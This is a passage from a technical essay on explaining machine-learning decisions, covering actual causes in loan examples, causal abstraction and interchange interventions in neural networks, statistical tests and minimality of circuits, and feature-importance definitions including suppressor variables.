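The actual causes of our applicant's approval are exactly the contrastive sets, the minimal sets of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. Kelly and Chockler prove that this holds whenever the inputs are independent. A witness $W$ matters only if it holds fixed something that would otherwise have changed. Changing one independent input leaves the others as they were, so we can drop $W$ from AC2, and what remains is the definition of a contrastive set.

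*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) connects causes with fault diagnosis, where an engineer looks for a minimal set of faulty components that would account for a machine's behaviour. To explain a prediction, Bertossi treats the opposite output as the expected one and each input as a component that may have an abnormal value. For our applicant, the minimal diagnoses are again $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$. The other features in a feature's diagnosis are its contingency set, which must also change before that feature makes a difference. For example, the contingency set for history is the guarantor.

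Causal definitions seem unnecessary if they only rename contrastive sets. One argument for keeping them is that responsibility gives each feature a score. The score is useful, but when inputs are independent it equals 1 divided by the size of the smallest contrastive set that contains the feature, so it summarises those sets without adding information.

Another reply is that an analyst who builds a causal model must state what can change. Bertossi notes that the analyst may declare some variables exogenous, which rules them out as causes and as contingencies. If we treat the applicant's clean history as fixed, the guarantor is no longer a cause of the approval, because having a guarantor never changes the decision for someone with a clean history. But we could get the same result without causal language by excluding applications with a blemished history when we look for contrastive sets.

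Causal definitions do add something when variables affect one another. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that checks men's credit and rejects all women without a check. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. Changing only her gender would not get her approved, because she would then fail the credit check, and neither would changing only her credit, because the bank would not look at it. Her only contrastive set is therefore gender and credit together, which suggests that they played equal parts.

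But the bank never looked at her credit. If we hold fixed, as a witness, the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan. Gender is therefore an actual cause by itself. No witness makes her credit a cause, and AC3 rules out gender and credit as a joint cause because gender alone is enough.

The same thing can happen in our loan example. Suppose the lender consults the guarantor field only if the history is not clean. Let $g = \neg x_2 \wedge x_3$ record whether the lender relied on a guarantor, so that the decision is $x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee g)$. Every applicant gets the same decision as before. For our applicant $g = 0$, and if we hold it there and remove the clean history, the lender refuses:

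| | Lender reads all three fields | Lender consults the guarantor only if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive sets | $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ | $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ |
| Actual causes among the fields | $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ | $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ |
| Responsibility of income, history, guarantor | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 0 |

With the second procedure, the clean history is a cause and the guarantor is not, which matches what happened. The history's degree of responsibility stays at 1/2 only because the formula counts the witness. No test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the two procedures, so an analyst must know the lender's intermediate steps to rule out the guarantor. ReX cannot make this kind of distinction because it treats the whole classifier as one step.

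Links between the inputs also affect which features count as causes. If a permanent job gives people an adequate income, and we include this link in the causal model, the job is an actual cause of the approval, because taking it away would also remove the income. This is true even though the job is not in any contrastive set for the rule itself, which does not use that field. Whether the job also helps the applicant repay is a separate question.

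### Uncertain causes and larger models

The Halpern–Pearl definition gives yes-or-no answers and usually assumes that the equations involve no chance. Urbaniak and colleagues extend it to a bank that checks the credit of 90% of men and 20% of women. Men who pass always get the loan, men who fail get it 5% of the time, women who pass get it 90% of the time, and the bank rejects everyone it does not check. Alice is a woman with bad credit. If she were a man with the same credit, her chance of approval would be 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If she were a woman with good credit, it would be 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Comparing these chances ranks credit above gender, although the bank most likely never checked her credit.

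The order reverses if we hold fixed that she did not fail a check. Changing her gender then gives her a 0.9 chance of approval, while changing her credit makes no difference. Urbaniak and colleagues' probabilistic causal impact score averages such comparisons over many possible witnesses instead of searching for one that works. Credit still gets a small share because the bank might have checked it.

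Averaging also makes larger models manageable. In tests, exact enumeration of causes ran out of time at 17 variables, while the averaging method still identified the right causes 85% of the time with 89 variables. Under certain conditions, a score is provably positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. But the analyst has to supply a complete causal model and decide how to weight the possible witnesses and alternative values, so two analysts can get different scores for the same decision. Sampling may also miss a cause that only a rare witness would reveal.

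Reyd and colleagues instead search for the actual causes. Earlier programs used general-purpose logic or optimisation software. They required yes-or-no variables and known equations, and usually returned only one cause. Reyd and colleagues' basic method starts by changing single variables. It keeps the changes that seem closest to preventing the outcome, then extends each by changing another variable or holding one fixed. The user must provide a rule of thumb for judging how close a change is to preventing the outcome.

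A second method uses the causal graph, which shows which variables directly affect others. It finds causes among the variables that directly affect the outcome, then works backwards through the variables that affect those. In a simulated security breach with ten attackers, it found every actual cause in about 1.2 seconds on average.

The method's accuracy depends on the graph. On 300 small random models, its exact version always found the full set of causes. With up to one incoming link per variable deleted from the graph, it found the full set in only 40% of the models. Adding a false link for each variable caused no errors but increased the computation. An analyst unsure whether one variable affects another is therefore safer including the link.

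## When does a causal account of a model's internals count as an explanation?

An analyst cannot determine from inputs and outputs alone whether a lender always reads all three fields or reads the guarantor field only if the credit history is not clean. But if a neural network makes the decisions, the analyst can learn something about its steps by intervening on its internal parts.

Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as the study of explanations with four properties:

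- Model-level: they concern the network itself, not the larger system of prompts and tools around it.
- Ontic: they refer to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: they trace the process from input to output without gaps.
- Falsifiable: some possible observation would refute them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's too. For example, $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_3)$ gives the same decisions as the lender's rule, $x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$. Both formulas are behaviourally faithful to a network that has learned the rule perfectly, but the network may not compute its answer by the steps in either formula.

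### Swapping one part of a calculation

Geiger and colleagues developed the theory of causal abstraction to compare such steps by experiment. They want to rule out plausible stories that have nothing to do with how a model works. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. The network has one hidden layer of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3, and always gets the sum right. An analyst suspects that it follows a two-step algorithm, which adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum $S$ and then adds the third. The analyst also suspects that L3 holds $S$, and tests this as follows:

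1. Run the algorithm on [1, 3, 5]. The partial sum is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on [4, 5, 6]. The partial sum is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Run it on [1, 3, 5] again, but replace the partial sum with the 9 from the other input. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the same swap in the network. Run it on [1, 3, 5], but overwrite L3 with the value it had for [4, 5, 6]. If the network outputs 14, this supports the hypothesis.

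This swap is an interchange intervention. Other outputs would suggest other roles for L3:

| What L3 holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The first number | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The second number | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 |
| The third number | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| The sum of all three | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

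An output of 12 would have two possible explanations, so the analyst needs to try many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = P\big[\,N(x;\ h \leftarrow h(x')) = A(x;\ v \leftarrow v(x'))\,\big],$$

where $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs, $v$ is a variable in the algorithm, and $h$ is the part of the network that supposedly holds it. If the outputs match in 900 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 0.9. If they match for every variable and every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment.

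The same kind of swap can distinguish two ways of computing the lender's rule. Suppose we run the network on our applicant, (1,1,1), and overwrite one intermediate value with the value it takes for an applicant who has no advantages. A network that first computes "history or guarantor" and then checks income refuses the loan. A network that computes "income and history" and "income and guarantor" separately still approves it, because the other value is unchanged.

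A network can get every ordinary answer right and still have a low interchange intervention accuracy. Developers who want a particular structure can train the network on swaps, for example to output 14 in the case above. Analysts of a finished network instead have to search for an alignment among an enormous number of possible ones.

A perfect score does not identify a single algorithm. Suppose each hidden neuron copies one input and the output neuron adds the three copies at once. For an algorithm that adds the first two numbers first, we can align the partial sum with L1 and L2 together. Swapping both gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as predicted, and the prediction is also right for every other pair of inputs. An algorithm that adds the last two numbers first also scores 1 if we align its partial sum with L2 and L3. It predicts 1 + 11 = 12, and the network outputs 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. The same is true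 of an algorithm that starts with the first and third numbers, so three different two-step algorithms score 1 on a network that adds all its inputs in one step.

### Alignments that fit almost anything

In larger networks, a variable may be spread across many neurons that also carry other information. Analysts therefore use an alignment map to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, then swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back. One method, distributed alignment search, learns the map by adjusting it until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible.

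Researchers normally use linear maps, which amount to rotating the activations, because they assume that networks store each variable along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any reversible map, we can align any algorithm with any network under five assumptions:

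- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as they do for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network and the algorithm both solve the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that actual inputs can produce. Roughly, it holds because the activations identify the input. A complicated enough map can use them to compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and then produce activations that make the network give that output. The map then performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

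The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so the researchers tested this on a small network. They trained it to take four items and answer yes if the first pair and the last pair both match or both differ. One algorithm for this task checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, this algorithm fitted the first two layers much better than the third, which might indicate where the network stores the two results. With flexible nonlinear maps, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer suggested a location. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on a network with random parameters. However, an algorithm that copies the first item and uses it later scored only about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the nonlinear maps were too small to learn a fit for that algorithm.

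The researchers then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each prompt describes two people, such as Juana and Kristi, who find a mango. If Kristi then gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose the right one. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps achieved perfect scores on untrained models of every size. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task. The untrained models could not solve it, so the maps must have supplied the missing ability.

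One response is to allow only linear maps. As the largest model learned the task, the score with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map was detecting something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues could not find a formal justification for this intuition. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may also have learned part of the task. Other researchers have found variables that networks store nonlinearly, which a linear map could miss.

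Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input. The nonlinear map scored low on sentences with names that were not in its training data, a problem that did not show up on an ordinary test set with familiar names. The same trade-off between flexibility and accuracy arose earlier with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations. Researchers never agreed on how flexible a probe should be.

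### Many explanations of one small network

Simple alignments can still leave several possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build this from simpler operations. For example, we can check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively.

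They tried the two usual strategies for explaining a network. The first finds a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then interprets its neurons. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its variables. Both algorithms they tried matched perfectly, with 159 different alignments in total.

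The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

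These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so a valid circuit with one useless connection added could be counted as a separate circuit. But it is harder to dismiss the finding that two different algorithms fit the same network perfectly.

Our applicant also has two minimal sufficient sets, and they do not conflict, because each is only a set of features that would be enough for approval. A claim about which algorithm a network uses is stronger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness assumes a single underlying process that an explanation should match. If the accepted tests cannot distinguish two accounts of that process, passing them does not show that either account is right.

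One reply that Méloux and colleagues consider is that more than one explanation can succeed if an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Finding a unique explanation requires stricter criteria. Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. This may still not be enough, because in the network that adds three copied numbers, each of the three two-step algorithms accounts for every hidden neuron.

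Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a less precise explanation than someone who needs a safety guarantee. On this view, "add the first two numbers, then the third" may be a useful summary of the adding network, as long as nobody takes it to describe the order of the network's steps.

### Do published circuits pass statistical tests?

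Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so researchers usually propose one and collect evidence for it. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual expectations about circuits into null hypotheses. Their tests combine ideas from the other two families of definition by using p-values to check whether a circuit is sufficient and minimal.

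To run a circuit alone, the analyst must choose what replaces the signals from the rest of the model, the same problem that arises when removing a feature from a prediction. Some researchers use zeros. Others use signals from a similar prompt that lacks the key information. For example, if the model must complete a sentence about a war that lasted from 1973 to 19-something, the replacement prompt can start the war in 1901, so almost any end year makes sense.

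The researchers devised three strict tests:

- Preservation: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's on a random example, the null hypothesis is $|P(\Delta > 0) - 1/2| < 0.1$.
- Localisation: without the circuit, the rest of the model should be unable to do the task. The null hypothesis is that its scores are independent of the full model's scores.
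- Minimality: every connection should matter. The researchers add random connections to the circuit, assume that these do nothing, and measure the effect of removing them. A connection in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than this.

They applied these tests to two circuits that other researchers had deliberately built into models and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones:

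| Circuit | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing the documentation of computer code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing which person receives an object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes a test if there is no significant evidence against it, so a bad circuit could pass when the test uses too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens with the tests for preservation and localisation.

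Despite the failures, the discovered circuits have some value. The circuits for people and years reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two did better than random circuits containing 30%. However, the researchers could remove about half the connections from the circuit for years, and about 20% from the circuit for people, without much effect on how well each matched the model.

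Measuring the damage from removing a circuit can also mislead. In tests of the circuits for people and years, removing the whole model appeared to do less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when the removed signals were replaced with signals from altered prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros, so the result reflects the choice of replacement more than the circuits.

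More than one circuit can pass all three kinds of test. Suppose a network has a separate part for each field on the loan form, and we remove a part by setting its output to 0. For our applicant, the parts for income and history are enough for approval. Removing both leads to a refusal, and we can't drop either from the circuit. The same is true of the parts for income and guarantor.

### Finding minimal circuits

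Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality. They illustrate them with a toy network that has two yes-or-no inputs, $a$ and $b$, and six parts. The parts compute $b$, $a$, $a$, $a \oplus b$, $a \oplus b$ and 0, where $\oplus$ means "exclusive or". The network combines all six with $\oplus$. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always $b$. A circuit is valid if it also always outputs $b$:

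| Grade | Example | Why it qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Parts 1 to 5 | Removing at least one of the parts, such as part 1, breaks it |
| Locally minimal | Parts 1, 2 and 3 | Removing any single part breaks it |
| Subset-minimal | Parts 2 and 4 | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it |
| Cardinally minimal | Part 1 | No smaller valid circuit exists |

The last two grades correspond to the minimal and minimum sets from earlier sections. The locally minimal circuit has the same weakness as some probabilistic explanations. We can't remove part 2 or part 3 alone, but we can remove both, because they cancel each other out. This is possible because validity is not monotone here. Part 1 is a valid circuit by itself, but adding part 2 makes it invalid.

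Circuits that meet the stronger grades of minimality generally take more work to find. For a network with $n$ parts, finding a quasi-minimal circuit requires a number of checks roughly proportional to $\log n$. Finding a locally minimal one can require a number proportional to $n^2$, because the algorithm repeatedly rechecks the remaining parts. If adding parts can never make a circuit invalid, a single pass with $n$ checks gives a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues proved that this condition holds if the circuit must match the network over a whole range of inputs and a range of replacement signals that is at least as wide and contains every mixture of its own signals.

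Finding the smallest circuit is harder. A blocking set is a group of parts whose removal leaves no valid circuit. Under the same condition, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that shares a part with every blocking set. This relation also connects sufficient and contrastive sets. Finding such a set is NP-complete even with the full list of blocking sets, although modern solvers often manage it. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three parts, which gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. Some circuits from the single-pass method were exactly that size, so they were the smallest possible.

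The researchers also compared circuits checked on sample inputs with circuits checked by a neural-network verifier. The verifier proves that the circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every small change to the inputs. The parts were single neurons for the handwritten digits and image filters for the rest:

| Images | Parts, sampled | Sampled circuits that held for all small changes | Parts, verified | Time per verified circuit |
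|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Small photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the verified circuits held, and they were only slightly larger. The choice of replacement signals also mattered. When the researchers found circuits by replacing the missing signals with zeros or averages, only 33% to 63% of those circuits still matched the network across the full range of realistic signals. Sampling was much faster, however, taking less than a second per circuit.

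### Random baselines and stated targets

A verifier can prove that a circuit matches a network, but not that the circuit is the only explanation or that an alignment map reflects what the network computes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns its comparison with a randomised network into a hypothesis test, whose null hypothesis is that the finding is no stronger than random computation would produce. When applied to probes, the test removed some false discoveries and made other effects look much smaller.

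Such a baseline would have exposed the nonlinear maps that scored perfectly on untrained language models. But it could not choose between two algorithms that both fit a trained network perfectly and fit random networks badly. The paper itself calls the baseline a very low bar, and proposes that researchers also specify three things: a distribution $\mu$ of causal questions about the network, a class of permitted explanations, and a measure $D$ of error. The best explanation $e$ is the one that minimises

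$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\,D\big(q(C),\, S_e(q)\big)\,\big],$$

where $q(C)$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the network $C$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives. The task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves the minimum, apart from harmless differences such as relabelling.

For the network that copies three numbers and adds them, the choice of explanation depends on what we ask. If we only ask what happens when we replace a partial sum, each two-step algorithm predicts the result perfectly for its own partial sum, so we have no reason to prefer one. If we also want a separate internal variable for each number, so that we can ask about replacing any one copy, none of the two-step algorithms is detailed enough, but a description with three copies and one addition is. The paper also recommends reporting a range of explanations that fit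 the evidence, much as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval.

This way of stating the problem also separates the effect of switching off one part of a network from the claim that a mechanism is located in that part. The effect is well defined and an analyst can measure it, but it does not establish where the mechanism is, because other parts may be able to do the same job. Researchers have switched off apparently important parts of language models and found that the behaviour continued.

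Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar demand in terms of causal inference. They want researchers to state the quantity they want to measure, the interventions that would reveal it, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For the adding network, the quantity is the change in the output when we replace a partial sum. The interventions swap in values from other inputs, and the equivalence class includes all three two-step algorithms. An analyst could then claim that L1 and L2 together affect the output only through the sum of the first two numbers, but not that the network adds those numbers first.

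Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Different kinds of evidence support different claims about it:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in one layer predict refusals | Analysts can detect refusal from this layer | This layer produces refusals |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new kinds of prompt |
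| A particular change would have made the model refuse one prompt that it answered | The change would have worked for that prompt | It would work for other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues think the hardest claims to support are those about what would have happened on a particular occasion. This is clearly right for a patient, since nobody can go back and withhold a treatment already given. The obstacle is smaller for a network, because an analyst can rerun it on the same prompt with one activation changed. But the result still depends on what the analyst holds fixed, as with the witnesses in the Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause.

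To see how often claims go beyond the evidence, the researchers classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as stronger than the reported evidence allowed, for example because a paper described activations as "encoding" something when it reported only a correlation. The figure depends on how the annotators interpreted such verbs, which some authors may use loosely, so it is better evidence of unclear wording than of false findings.

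Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues proposed a more pragmatic approach, which judges interpretability methods by their success on practical test tasks.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test supports a wider conclusion only if explanations that fail in real use would also fail the test. They cite the example of probes built on sparse autoencoders, which failed when the data changed. Developers who use a probe to monitor a model may not need a unique explanation, but they need to know which input changes could make the probe fail.

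## Why can a feature matter to the model and not to the world?

Even a complete account of how a network computes its output would not tell a lender which fields on the loan form are related to repayment. Raskutti and colleagues separate these questions by defining importance through its absence. For each meaning of "important", they state a null, the condition under which a feature's importance is zero:

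| Null | Feature $j$ is irrelevant if | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every input $x$ | Does the model's formula use the feature? |
| Marginal | $Y \perp X_j$ | Does the feature carry information about the outcome by itself? |
| Conditional | $Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$ | Does it add information to the other features? |
| Risk-based | $R^*_{-j} = R^*$ | Would the best predictor of a given kind do worse without it? |
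| Causal | $P(Y \mid do(X_j = a)) = P(Y \mid do(X_j = b))$ for all $a$ and $b$ | Would changing it in the world change the outcome? |

Here $R^*$ is the lowest expected error that any predictor in a chosen class can achieve, and $R^*_{-j}$ is the lowest expected error among predictors in that class that ignore feature $j$. Only the functional null concerns a particular model. It also has local versions, since a model may ignore a feature for all inputs near $x$ but use it elsewhere.

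### When the nulls coincide

Raskutti and colleagues proved that some of these nulls are equivalent under certain conditions, and gave examples where the conditions fail:

- **Functional and conditional.** These coincide if the outcome is exactly $f(X)$, with no noise, $f$ is smooth enough, and the feature can still vary when the others are fixed. Duplicates break the last condition. If $X_1$ always equals $X_2$, both are conditionally null, even though the formula $f = (X_1 + X_2)/2$ uses both.
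- **Risk-based and conditional.** As with LOCO, these coincide if the class contains the best possible predictors and the measure of error is one like cross-entropy. Suppose $X_2 = X_1^2$ and $Y = X_1^2$. Then $X_2$ is conditionally null, but a linear predictor does worse without it because no straight line in $X_1$ can reproduce a square.
- **Marginal and causal.** These coincide if an experimenter assigns the feature at random. Without random assignment, a common cause can link a feature to an outcome that it does not affect, as air pressure links a barometer to a storm.
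- **Conditional and marginal.** If a feature is independent of the other features, being conditionally null implies being marginally null. The reverse does not hold, even for independent features.

The conditional and causal nulls can also differ. If a permanent job affects repayment only by raising income, the job adds no information about repayment once we know income, but giving people permanent jobs would still change how many repay.

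### The same scores under different definitions

To see how much the choice of null matters in practice, Raskutti and colleagues simulated data in ten ways. Each data set had 18 features, of which 12 were pure noise, and 50, 500 or 5,000 observations. They computed each method's scores once, then measured what share of the total importance went to null features under each definition. Five of the simulations included features like these:

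| Feature | Irrelevant | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of a feature that determines the outcome | Conditional, risk-based, functional, causal | Marginal |
| Noisy measurement of a hidden cause | Causal | Marginal, conditional, risk-based, functional |
| Early link in a causal chain | Conditional, risk-based, functional | Marginal, causal |
| Squared copy of a feature, with only linear predictors allowed | Conditional, functional, causal | Marginal, risk-based |
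| Feature that changes the outcome's spread but not its average | Risk-based, functional | Marginal, conditional, causal |

Simple correlation assigned importance to the noisy copies, which is correct under the marginal definition and wrong under the others. With enough data, knockoffs assigned them almost none. SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's accuracy among features, assigned importance to the early links in the chains, because they help predict the outcome whenever the later links are missing. A Shapley value above zero therefore does not show that accuracy would fall without the feature.

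A feature can also score zero even though the model uses it. For example, partial dependence tracks the model's average output as one feature varies. If $f = x_j x_k$ and $X_k$ is independent of $X_j$ and averages zero, this average is zero for every value of $x_j$, even though $f$ depends on $x_j$. Raskutti and colleagues found a similar problem on images of handwritten zeros. When a network was very confident, its output hardly responded to small changes in the image, so saliency maps based on the slope were almost blank. Integrated gradients, which add up the slope along a path from a blank image, still highlighted pixels.

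They also compared twelve methods on 461 tumour samples, using 300 molecular measurements to predict the type of cancer. Integrated gradients gave the protein beta-catenin a high score because the model's predictions changed sharply as the protein's level varied, but knockoffs did not detect any information in it beyond what the other features provided. The model's average prediction hardly varied with the level of one microRNA, a small regulatory molecule, but knockoffs and the lasso ranked it highly. Nobody knows the correct answer for these data, so the comparison shows that the methods disagree but not which of them is right.

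The labels in the simulations are not always right either. In one, the outcome depends on the average of two nearly identical features. The second feature is labeled causally null, but by the simulation's equation, setting it to a new value would change the outcome.

### A feature that only removes noise

None of the ten simulations included a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome by itself but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use a very simple example, with $X_2$ independent of $Y$ and

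$$X_1 = Y - X_2.$$

Suppose our lender wants to estimate how much an applicant usually saves in a month ($Y$). The form asks how much the applicant saved last month ($X_1$) and whether there was a one-off bill, such as a boiler repair ($X_2$). The applicant paid the bill out of that month's savings, and we assume that the size of these bills is unrelated to how much people usually save. The best model adds the bill back:

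$$f(X_1, X_2) = X_1 + X_2 = Y.$$

The bill is marginally null because it alone gives the lender no information about usual savings. It is conditionally relevant because the lender can calculate usual savings exactly from the bill and last month's savings together. The formula gives the two equal weight. But the bill is causally null, since a broken boiler does not change how much someone usually saves. Last month's savings are also causally null, because they are an effect of the applicant's usual savings, not a cause.

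There are two ways to change the bill, and they affect the model differently. Suppose an applicant usually saves 500, had a bill of 200, and so saved 300:

| | Saved last month | Bill | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Someone changes the bill entry to 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| The boiler never broke | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Editing only the entry for the bill changes the model's output. Changing the actual bill also changes the savings by the opposite amount, so the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues mean the second kind of change when they write that interventions on $X_2$ would not affect the model's output. They argue that such examples make it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

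This matters when the feature is a protected attribute. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct for this difference. Its predictions are independent of sex, but an auditor who sees a large weight on sex might conclude that the model treats men and women differently. Fairness researchers call this independence demographic parity, and Raskutti and colleagues point out that it is the marginal null applied to the prediction. Removing sex from the inputs would break parity, because the model could no longer correct for the difference in the marker.

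### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues want explanation methods to give suppressors no importance. They say that a method has the statistical association property if

$$\text{the method gives } X_j \text{ a significant non-zero score} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y.$$

In other words, a method may call a feature important only if the feature is related to the outcome by itself. Drawing on earlier proofs, they list popular methods that violate this:

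- gradients and integrated gradients;
- LIME;
- Shapley values, with either marginal or conditional filling;
- permutation importance and partial dependence;
- counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction;
- pixel flipping, which removes features and measures the loss of accuracy;
- layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass a score backwards through a network.

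We can compute Shapley values for the applicant with the boiler. Suppose people's usual savings average 500, their bills average 100, and both quantities follow normal distributions with the same spread. The applicant then saved 100 less than average and had a bill 100 above average, and the estimate of 500 is average. With marginal filling, savings get –100 and the bill gets +100. With conditional filling, learning the savings first lowers the estimate by 50, and then learning the bill raises it by 50. If we learn the bill first, neither step changes the estimate. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of –25 for savings and +25 for the bill. Both fillings therefore give credit to the bill, which is unrelated to the outcome.

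Many of the earlier proofs come from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They worked out each method's scores by hand for a task with two classes, $Y = \pm 1$. The first feature is $Y$ plus noise, and the second is only noise. If the two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the weights of the best linear model satisfy

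$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor's weight is about as large as the informative feature's. In other cases it is more than twice as large, so an analyst cannot filter out suppressors by ignoring features with low scores.

A few methods gave the suppressor an importance of exactly zero. One uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. Another plots the model's average output among people who share a value of the feature, and a third measures how much this average varies. A version of Shapley values based on the share of variation explained also gave it zero, but only when the researchers approximated the values with a single model instead of training a new one for each set of features.

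*Scrutinizing XAI* used artificial images of 64 pixels. The pixels that depended on the class were all in the left half, and a strong distracting pattern covered parts of both halves. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 data sets and checked how well each explanation method ranked the class-dependent pixels above the rest, where 0.5 is the score for guessing and 1 is perfect. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6, while the covariance method came close to 1. But the benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is related to the class by itself. In linear data, covariance measures almost exactly that, so the covariance method's high score largely follows from the definition.

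Haufe and colleagues conclude that methods without the property can't reliably serve three common purposes:

- **Diagnosis.** A doctor who sees that a model relies on a feature known to be unrelated to the disease may reject a good model.
- **Discovery.** A scientist may report a link between a feature and a disease when there is none.
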